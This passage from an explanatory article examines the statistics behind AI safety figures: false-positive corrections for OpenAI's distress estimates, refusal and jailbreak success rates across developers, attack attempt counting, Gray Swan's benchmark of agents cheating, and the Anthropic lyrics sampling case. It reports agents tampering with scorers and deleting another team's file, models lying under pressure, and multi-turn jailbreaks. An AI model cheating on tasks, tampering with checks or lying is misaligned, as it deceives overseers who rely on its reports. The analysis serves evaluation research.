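Suppose 0.07% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users there are 700 real cases, and the grader catches 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. That makes 1,629 flags in total, of which 61% are false. The observed rate is about 0.16%, more than double the true rate.

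OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compares this to testing for a rare disease. But it doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its system, or say whether it corrected the published shares.

With those two numbers, anyone could do the correction by rearranging the formula:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

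If OpenAI's 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users its system flagged, and the system's sensitivity is 90%, the true share depends heavily on the system's specificity.

| Specificity | True share of users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.067% | 530,000 |
| 99.97% | 0.044% | 360,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.022% | 180,000 |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 |

At a specificity of 99.9%, the formula gives a negative number, because false flags alone would exceed 0.07%. So either OpenAI's system is more specific than that or the company has already removed some of the false flags. The reported figure could also be too low. If specificity were perfect but sensitivity were only 50%, the true share would be 0.14%, or about 1.1 million people.

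False flags are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting messages. If the system judges each message separately, someone who sends 20 messages in a week has 20 chances to be falsely flagged. If specificity is 99.99% per message and errors are independent, about 0.2% of healthy users who send that many messages would be flagged at least once that week. That is nearly three times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. Heavy users would be especially likely to be counted by mistake.

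False flags can also make a company understate its improvement. Suppose OpenAI's grader wrongly marks 2% of good responses as bad and catches all the bad ones. If the observed failure rate falls from 10% to 3.5%, a reduction of 65%, the true rate falls from about 8.2% to 1.5%, a reduction of 81%.

### Checking the grader

To estimate specificity, clinicians would label a random sample of ordinary conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. By the rule of three, which also set the sample size for the hospital summaries, they would have to read about 30,000 healthy conversations, with no false flags from the grader, to show that specificity is above 99.99%.

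Starting with the flagged cases takes less work. By labeling a random 400 of them, clinicians can estimate the share that are real to within about five percentage points. The true prevalence is then the observed rate multiplied by that share and divided by the sensitivity. In the example above, 0.163% × 38.7% ÷ 90% gives 0.07% again.

Sensitivity is hard to measure, as it was for the hospital summaries, because missed cases are rare. In the example, only about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case. OpenAI could have clinicians read more of the conversations that the grader nearly flagged and fewer of the rest, then weight the results to represent all traffic. This would still miss people whose distress looks nothing like the cases the grader detects. Since clinicians disagree fairly often, at least two should label each case, and OpenAI should publish how often they differed.

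Outsiders can't do this work without the conversations, which are about as private as any data a company holds. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do, and suggested that better public datasets could narrow the gap. The gap is very wide for this subject. OpenAI's experiment with public conversations used 100,000 of them. If one message were taken from each, at a rate of 0.01%, only about ten would show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI could still publish its grader's sensitivity and specificity without revealing any conversation.

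### Simulated users in 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI introduced a test in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to what it says. The test grades every message the model sends, while the older tests grade only the final response in a fixed conversation. It can therefore detect a model that responds well at first but gradually gives in to the user. The table shows the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies, calculated from the scores in the GPT-5.6 card from July.

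| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 24.7% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.0% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 4.7% | 14.4% |

Newer models have not always done better. GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4 in all three categories, and GPT-5.6 Sol did even worse on self-harm. Sol's failure rate on mental health was 95% lower than GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI forecast a reduction of only about 40% in ordinary traffic.

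OpenAI reports failures as a share of messages and doesn't give the length of the conversations. If each conversation contained ten replies from the model, a 14.4% failure rate could mean that every reply was bad in 14.4% of conversations, or that every conversation contained at least one bad reply. For someone in danger, one reply that helps with self-harm may matter more than the average failure rate.

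The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol became the ChatGPT model for paying users. On self-harm, 9.9% of its messages broke the policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant difference. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during experiments with real users, and it released the model while promising to investigate the disparity.

The experiments are reassuring only if they were large enough. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.1 addendum that such trials have wide error bars because bad responses are so rare. Suppose 2.7 in 100,000 responses break the self-harm policy, as OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4, and a new model triples the rate. In a trial with 100,000 responses from each model, the expected number of bad responses would be about three from the old model and eight from the new one. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap that small. With a million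 responses from each, the expected numbers would be 27 and 81, and the difference would be hard to miss. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its experiments.

Some later claims of improvement don't even include a starting score. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described brief "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and training to spot risk that builds up gradually. It reported that in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance improved by 50%". If this means the share of safe responses grew by half, the earlier share was at most two thirds, since the new one can't exceed 100%. At least a third of the earlier responses in that test would then not have counted as safe. The new share could be anything from near zero to 100%.

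In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories of the simulated-user test. OpenAI hasn't said whether the October 2025 rates of 0.07% and 0.15% have since gone up or down.

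## Refusal and attack rates in system cards

Many of the figures in system cards concern requests that a model should refuse, such as for help with fraud or a weapon, and attacks that try to make it comply anyway. Developers use different prompts, rules and safeguards in these tests, so a 7% failure rate at one company could be a better result than 1% at another.

### OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score

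In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI scored models on a measure it calls "not_unsafe". A language model checks whether each response contains anything unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy. The score is the share of responses that pass, so a score of 0.985 means 1.5% failed.

A response passes if it refuses or leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which might answer a sensitive biology question in general terms without the details that would help someone do harm. Counting only refusals would have misjudged those answers. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so readers also need to know how often a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects.

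Scores close to 1 can make large differences in failure rate look small. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests about violence, o3 scored 0.992 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.999. OpenAI describes the two models as generally "on par" in these tests, but the failure rate fell from 0.8% to 0.1%. Whether that drop could be due to chance depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give alongside the scores.

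OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests had become too easy to be of much use, because recent models passed nearly all of it. If a new model halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tester would need about 47,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rate fell from 20% to 10%, about 200 prompts per model would be enough. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set of longer conversations, the "Production Benchmarks", and announced that it would soon stop publishing the old one.

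On the harder set, gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation, by margins too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's staff read the sexual exploitation failures and judged that they violated the policy but were low in severity. The score doesn't measure severity because it counts every violation equally.

OpenAI calls these conversations "representative of production data", but it deliberately made them harder, as with its Challenging Prompts. Test results can still track real use quite well. On test conversations, gpt-5-main's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

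### Grok 4 and its instructions

For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, making thousands in all. Another model graded whether Grok 4 refused. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of the requests, and 0% or 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. These figures are rounded to whole percentages, so if there were 3,000 requests, Grok 4 could have answered 14 and the reported rate would still be 0%.

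The result also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. xAI put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in Grok 4's system prompt. It writes that the policy led Grok to refuse "far more" harmful requests and that the warning "greatly reduces" the success of attacks, but it doesn't report the rates without them. The two columns in its table are for two products, the Grok website and the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0% comes from the model's training and how much from the system prompt.

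xAI did publish both numbers for a different behavior a month later. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes a test of 1,000 questions that put the model under pressure to lie. The tester compares each answer with what the model states when it has no reason to lie, and counts the contradictions.

| Grok 4 Fast | Dishonest answers, usual system prompt | With an added instruction to be truthful |
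|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 47% | 21% |
| Reasoning off | 63% | 54% |

The added instruction was not part of the product, so xAI was right to use the 47% in its main table. It also recommended that developers who need truthful answers turn reasoning on and add such an instruction. However, a reader might compare the 47% with Grok 4's 43% and conclude that the two models were about equally honest, although xAI had included an honesty instruction in Grok 4's system prompt. With an honesty instruction of some kind in both, the rates are 43% for Grok 4 and 21% for the other model.

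A setting can have an even larger effect when a model is under attack. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models in *Proprietary Problems* and found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. Someone using another company's app built on that model would probably not know whether reasoning was on.

Even within one developer's cards, an attack doesn't always raise the rate, so a low rate under attack doesn't guarantee an even lower one without it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of the harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. When xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message, the rates fell to 2% and 0%. Perhaps Grok treated the jailbreak as a sign of bad intent.

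### Comparing developers

Newer tests differ just as much. The table includes a Google model's results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Tester | Requests | Counted as a failure | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | The model doesn't refuse | The model's own training | 8.5% |
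| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Hacking requests that could serve defenders or attackers | The model complies | Standard product safeguards | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Harmful requests, single and in longer conversations | A harmful response | With and without the Claude website's system prompt | Better with the system prompt |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Gray Swan | Jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons | A break within one attempt | In place | 5.7% |

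Readers can't use the three percentages to rank the models. The first two concern hacking, but OpenAI used jailbreaks, and its figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that separate classifiers, programs that screen for harmful use, provide another layer of protection. On the same jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. That comparison is sound for the effects of the model's training.

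xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* does compare developers on a single test, and each model had its maker's standard safeguards. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%. But xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse. Many hacking questions are useful to people who defend computer systems, and xAI's rivals may allow some of these on purpose. The figures partly measure how closely each company's policy matches xAI's. To its credit, xAI also reported refusals of harmless requests, which were at or near zero for all five models it compared.

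The definitions differ in ordinary refusal tests as well. Both OpenAI and xAI use a language model as the grader, but OpenAI's checks for unsafe content, while xAI's checks whether Grok answered a request it should have refused. A careful, general answer could pass the first test and fail the second. The policies also cover different subjects. The policy xAI published for Grok 4 Fast lists crimes such as fraud by deception, hacking, and making weapons or illegal drugs, but not hate speech or harassment, both of which OpenAI tests for. A model could therefore write hateful material without raising the rate xAI reports.

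Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, with mixed results compared with Mythos 5. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is the same model with classifiers added, so the test results leave out the classifiers' effect. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also block some harmless requests. For Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with the website's system prompt than through the API without one, so a business that builds on the API may not get the website's results.

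Outside testers can at least give every model the same test. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time, about a quarter of Gemini 4 Neon's rate. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models together, partly because scattered tests had made it hard to tell whether safety was keeping up with ability.

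### Counting attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose a test has 100 cases, each with a different harmful goal, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on the first attempt. The chance of eventual success depends on how that 5% is spread over the cases.

| How vulnerable the cases are | Cases broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 5% chance per attempt | 5% | 40% | 99% |
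| 4 cases have an 80% chance, 30 have 5%, 30 have 1%, and 36 have none | 5% | 19% | 53% |
| 5 cases always break and 95 never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row uses the same formula as for GPT-5's responses, with attempts in place of claims. If a developer's reported rate rises more slowly than that, some cases are much weaker than others. The weak ones break early, leaving cases that are harder to break for later attempts. A single rate of 5% is consistent with all three rows, but publishing the rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts would let readers see which row a model resembles.

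Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% on most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked, and 49 attempts were enough to turn many of those small chances into successes.

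Attack success rates vary between attackers as well as between test cases. Gray Swan runs public contests in which volunteers try to break models, and its tracker lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once. If everyone had made the average of more than 1,200 attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, nearly all of them would have broken a model. The participants who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up early, and some people are better at breaking models.

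An attack success rate can be almost meaningless without the number of attempts. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". That can't be literally true, because 94.3% of 15 is about 14.1, which is not a whole number. Presumably attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of the cases. If the attempts were independent and the cases equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that result.

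Testers must also decide whether a long conversation is one attempt or many. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but attacks over several turns succeeded 11.2% of the time against Claude and 24.7% against GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points over several turns, while the rates for three Amazon models fell, so no fixed conversion between single-message and multi-turn rates would work for all of these models.

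Money is another possible measure of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no method costing less than about $14,000 that worked across such requests against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They found far cheaper methods against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate when assessing the risk from a determined attacker, but it will fall when someone finds a cheaper attack.

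### When attack rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate estimates its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Recruiting more patients would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair. To avoid unfair comparisons of attack success rates, testers have to specify which outputs count as harmful, which requests they want to draw conclusions about, and what resources the attacker has.

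Even when the quantities match, the grader's errors can make equal rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the grader catches 76% of the real successes against the first system and counts 16% of the failures as successes, but the corresponding figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. A developer that reports only its grader's overall accuracy would miss this problem.

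Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose graders often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model and each type of attack.

A crude grader can inflate an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The apparent success rate was 100% when the grader looked only for phrases that signal a refusal, 50% when another language model, Qwen3, judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by hand. An answer can contain no standard refusal phrase and still be useless to an attacker. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

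Attacks also come in many variants, and researchers often publish the result for only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues for also reporting how much success varies between variants and what share of cases they break together. If two variants each break 30% of cases, together they could break anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much those cases overlap. A developer that defends against only the better-known variant may therefore fix only half of the problem.

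### Small tests and rare failures

A developer usually wants to know how often its model will fail over millions of conversations, but its test may have only a thousand prompts. By the rule of three, a thousand prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million similar requests.

Running each prompt many times can reveal failures that a single try misses. Suppose all 1,000 prompts pass on the first try, but over 100 tries each, two of them fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 0.02%, so the best forecast for a million similar requests is 200 failures rather than zero. The developer also learns which prompts to investigate.

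Repeating a test doesn't reveal failures on prompts it leaves out. If one request in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer, a random set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such request, however often the developer runs it. Forecasting from such a set requires an assumption about how much worse the worst prompts in a million are than the worst in a thousand. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations reduces this problem because it uses far more prompts, but it still misses the rarest failures. Attacks are harder to forecast because attackers deliberately look for requests that no one has tested.

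### Gray Swan's figures for cheating

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker with a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as editing files, instead of only answering questions. Faisal describes cheating as tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

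The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

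Chance can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%, but smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be much smaller than it looks. Five runs of one scenario also provide less information than runs of five different scenarios, as with hospital summaries of the same patient.

The average counts every scenario equally, whether or not its situation is common at work. For an employer whose tasks resemble only a few of the scenarios, the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes, are more useful than the average.

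The UK government's AI Security Institute measured cheating differently. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In the institute's hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences that small could easily be chance. The institute warns that its automated monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher. These figures can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8% on Gray Swan's test, cheats less than its predecessors, because the tasks and the definition both changed.

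Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though according to Faisal it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Its list of changes for December 2 includes a credit to Meta on the cheating test. Nvidia's very poor result for Nemotron suggests that a partnership doesn't secure a good score, but one result can't rule out subtler influence, such as on which tests Gray Swan chooses to build.

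Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. Outsiders can recalculate the averages from the published data, but they can't read every scenario to judge whether the behavior Gray Swan counted as cheating really was cheating.

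## Song lyrics in Claude: how a court set the sample

In October 2023, music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, alleging that it copied the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude and that Claude reproduces lyrics when people ask for them. The publishers needed Anthropic's records to find out how often users asked for lyrics and got them.

The relevant records are hundreds of millions of pairs of user prompts and Claude outputs from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. Anthropic argued that broad searches of them all would be burdensome and technically infeasible. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the company to produce a "statistically significant sample" instead (*Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025). She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample didn't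 represent the six-month period.

Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen (2025) pointed out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* that statisticians don't normally call a sample "statistically significant". They use the term for a result that chance is unlikely to explain. Chen took the court to mean a representative sample, large enough to estimate how often users sought lyrics. The size needed depends on how rare the requests are and how precise the estimate has to be.

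### The sample-size formula

For a very large dataset, Chen gave this formula:

n = Z²(1 − p) ÷ (E²p)

Here n is the number of records needed, and Z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The expected prevalence, p, is the share of records expected to contain what is being counted. E is the relative margin of error, expressed as a fraction of p. If p is 0.006% and E is 25%, the estimate would typically fall within a quarter of 0.006% either way, between 0.0045% and 0.0075%.

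The share found in a random sample of n records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and in about 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to E × p and solving for n gives the formula.

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, and the formula simplifies to np ≈ Z²/E². Since np is the expected number of relevant records in the sample, the precision depends almost entirely on that number. A 25% margin requires about 61 relevant records, and a 5% margin requires about 1,537. If relevant records are rarer, these numbers barely change, but the sample must be larger to find that many.

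### One million records or 24.5 million

Anthropic proposed a sample of 1 million records and the publishers proposed 24.5 million, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025). Both used 95% confidence and a prevalence of 0.006%. The sample sizes differed because Anthropic used a 25% margin of error and the publishers used 5%. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the margin of error, so a margin one fifth as wide requires 25 times as many records.

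The formula gives 1,024,365 records with Anthropic's inputs and about 25.6 million with the publishers'. The publishers may have reached their figure of 24.5 million by correcting for the size of the dataset, because a sample that includes a noticeable share of all the records is slightly more precise than the formula assumes. That correction would explain the difference if the dataset held roughly 570 million records. The exact number is under seal.

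The publishers argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to search for their lyrics. But random sampling is a poor way to find a particular event. If there were 500 million records, even the publishers' sample would have only about a 5% chance of including any given one. Searching the founder's account would be far more reliable, and van Keulen had already ordered Anthropic to identify its employees' records.

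Anthropic replied that the publishers had always described requests for lyrics as extremely common. This objection was fair, because the more common the requests are, the smaller the sample needs to be.

At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' expert accepted margins of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen accepted margins from 10% to 50%, so their ranges overlapped between 10% and 25%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, the margin for a sample of 5 million, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025).

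| Sample | Records | Relative margin of error | Requests expected at 0.006% | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | 25% | 60 | 45 to 75 |
| Court's order | 5 million | 11.3% | 300 | 266 to 334 |
| Publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 | 1,395 to 1,545 |

Anthropic had weakened its own case for a 25% margin. In paragraph 9 of her declaration, Chen cited published research to show that statisticians widely accept this margin for very rare events. One citation had a title that didn't exist and authors who had never worked together. Anthropic's side had used Claude to format the citations, and Claude had attached the false details to a link to a real article. A manual check missed the error. Chen's arithmetic was correct, but Van Keulen called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", struck the paragraph, and wrote that it undermined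 the credibility of the whole declaration.

### A prevalence that nobody had measured

Chen defined p as the rate at which users request lyrics, which differs from the rate at which Claude supplies copied lyrics because Claude may refuse a request or get the words wrong. If Claude supplied copied lyrics in answer to one request in five, a sample with 300 requests would contain about 60 such answers. The margin of error for their prevalence would be about 25%, which the publishers had rejected as too imprecise.

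The sample was even less suited to the 499 songs in the lawsuit. Even if all 300 requests were for those songs, there would be fewer than one per song on average. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the sampling was aimed at other songs, to show whether requests for lyrics were typical of how people used Claude.

The formula also requires an estimate of p before anyone has drawn the sample that will measure it. This estimate often comes from a small pilot sample, but Chen wrote that no pilot sample was available. She relied on a manual review of some of the records, suggested that the rate could easily be as low as 0.01%, and then repeated the calculation with 0.006% as an extremely low case. The publishers accepted 0.006% only for the sake of argument. They objected that no single rate could cover all the kinds of prompts and outputs in dispute.

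Other evidence suggests that 0.006% may have been too low. That rate would mean 30,000 requests for lyrics in a dataset of 500 million records. Yet Anthropic's targeted searches for the 499 songs alone found about 15,000 records, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). Some of these may have been the publishers' own tests, and a record can mention a song without asking for its lyrics. But people presumably asked for the lyrics of many other songs too.

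The publishers had also alleged that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric". Two million would be 0.4% of 500 million, or 67 times the assumed rate. This is weaker evidence, because people who want help writing an original song also use the word.

A wrong guess about p changes the precision of the result but doesn't bias it. If the true rate were 0.06%, the sample would contain about 3,000 requests and the margin would shrink to 3.6%. If the true rate were 0.0006%, the sample would contain only about 30 requests and the margin would be 36%. Whoever analyzes the sample should therefore recalculate the margin from the number of requests found.

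The margin of error also doesn't cover mistakes in finding those requests. As with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, wrongly flagged requests could easily outnumber the 300 real ones, so people would need to check every flagged request.

### Half the sample from 27 days

Van Keulen ordered Anthropic to draw half of the records from before the lawsuit and half from after it, selecting them at random within each period. The first 2.5 million come from the 27 days from September 22 to October 18, 2023, the day the publishers sued, and the other 2.5 million from the following 156 days. The publishers had proposed using a fixed set of days around the filing, but Chen objected that those days could be unusual, partly because the publishers might have been testing Claude at the time.

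The first period covers 15% of the days but supplies 50% of the sample. Its share of the traffic was probably below 15%, since the number of Claude users varied by month and was presumably growing. Each early record was therefore much more likely to be selected than each later one. Calculating an overall rate requires weighting each period's rate by its share of the traffic.

Suppose 10% of the traffic came before the lawsuit and 90% after it, and the sample produced these results:

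| | Before the lawsuit | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the sample | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Requests for lyrics found | 500 | 125 |
| Rate in the sample | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Share of all traffic | 10% | 90% |
| Rate × share | 0.002% | 0.0045% |

The last row adds up to 0.0065%, the best estimate of the rate over the six months. Dividing the 625 requests by 5 million uses the same records and labels but produces 0.0125%, nearly twice as much, because it gives the early period five times its proper weight.

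The court's 11.3% margin doesn't strictly apply to a sample divided this way. If the true rate were 0.006% in both periods, with the same 10% and 90% traffic shares, the margin for the overall rate would be about 14.5%, because only half of the sample would come from the period with 90% of the traffic. A random sample of 5 million from the whole six months would have been better for estimating one overall rate.

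The equal split is better for comparing the two periods. At a rate of 0.006%, each half would contain about 150 requests, so the rates would have to differ by about a quarter for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Without the split, a period with 10% of the traffic would have contributed only about 30 requests.

The comparison matters because the two sides disagree about Claude's "guardrails", the safeguards meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics. The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, while Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. A useful test would be to compare the share of lyric requests that produced lyrics before and after the lawsuit. But with 150 requests from each period, even a drop from 40% to 30% could be due to chance. A larger drop could have causes other than new guardrails, such as a change in the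 songs people asked for.

### The publishers' failed attempts

The publishers had people prompt Claude for lyrics before they sued, and some of those tests may be in Anthropic's sample, which could distort it considerably. Suppose the publishers sent 2,000 prompts during the 27 days before the lawsuit, when Claude's users generated 50 million records. The sample takes one in 20 of these records, so it would include about 100 of the publishers' prompts. At a rate of 0.006%, it would include only about 150 requests for lyrics from everyone else.

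Anthropic therefore asked for the investigators' usernames. Van Keulen refused, because the usernames would have let the company find the prompts. In October 2025 she instead ordered the publishers to disclose three numbers: how many of their prompts were in the sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. Anthropic could then subtract the publishers' tests from the totals without seeing the prompts.

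The publishers' evidence also lacked a denominator. By May 2025 they had handed over about 4,659 prompts with Claude's outputs, which they described as all the ones they had relied on. They did not hand over the others, which presumably hadn't supported their case. If all 4,659 had produced lyrics, the success rate would be 93% out of 5,000 attempts but only 1% out of 465,900.

Anthropic asked the court to order the publishers to produce the rest, arguing that successes would mean little if they came after hundreds of failed attempts. Van Keulen denied the request that May. She ruled that it was too broad and that the undisclosed prompts were attorney work product (material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually can't see). She left Anthropic free to make a narrower request later.

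By October, the publishers planned to argue that their investigators had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails, so van Keulen decided that Anthropic must be able to show "the number of times its guardrails did not fail". *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that in November she extended the order for three numbers to the 15,000 records from the targeted searches. The publishers had objected that those records weren't a random sample and that figures from them could mislead. They were right that the records can't be used to estimate how often Claude's users in general obtain lyrics. But they wanted to use examples from the same set as evidence against the guardrails, so Anthropic had good reason to find out which ones came from the publishers' investigators.

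In December, van Keulen went further, writing that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...", according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). The publishers had to produce every prompt that their investigators and client witnesses had submitted in tests after the lawsuit began, whether or not it worked. The order, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision*, also covered prompts that lawyers had drafted for those people to use. The publishers had to give only statistics for tests before the lawsuit.

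Van Keulen treated the two periods differently because the publishers planned to use the tests for different purposes. Their witnesses would testify that, even with guardrails in place, they had obtained lyrics using prompts that "anyone could do". To challenge that, Anthropic needed to see whether the successful prompts were ordinary questions or elaborate jailbreaks, which it couldn't learn from a count. The publishers would use the earlier tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to obtain and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. She thought the ratio of successes to failures was enough for Anthropic to question those claims.

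The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a success, particularly when Claude produced "hallucinated" lyrics. Van Keulen required separate counts of positive results, disputed results, guardrail refusals and other non-infringing outputs. For example, if 1,000 attempts produced 300 clear copies and 200 disputed ones, Anthropic could report a success rate of 30% and the publishers 50%. The judge could then see that the disputed outputs accounted for the difference.

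A full list of attempts still wouldn't show how often ordinary users obtain lyrics, because investigators choose prompts meant to produce them. *Split decision* makes a similar point and suggests that records of real use may be better evidence. Its author disclosed on his blog, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, that he took part in a brief supporting Anthropic in the case, but the argument is sound if the question is about typical use. In the separate lawsuit over news articles in ChatGPT, the parties have fought over a sample of 20 million real conversations.

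### The case in late 2026

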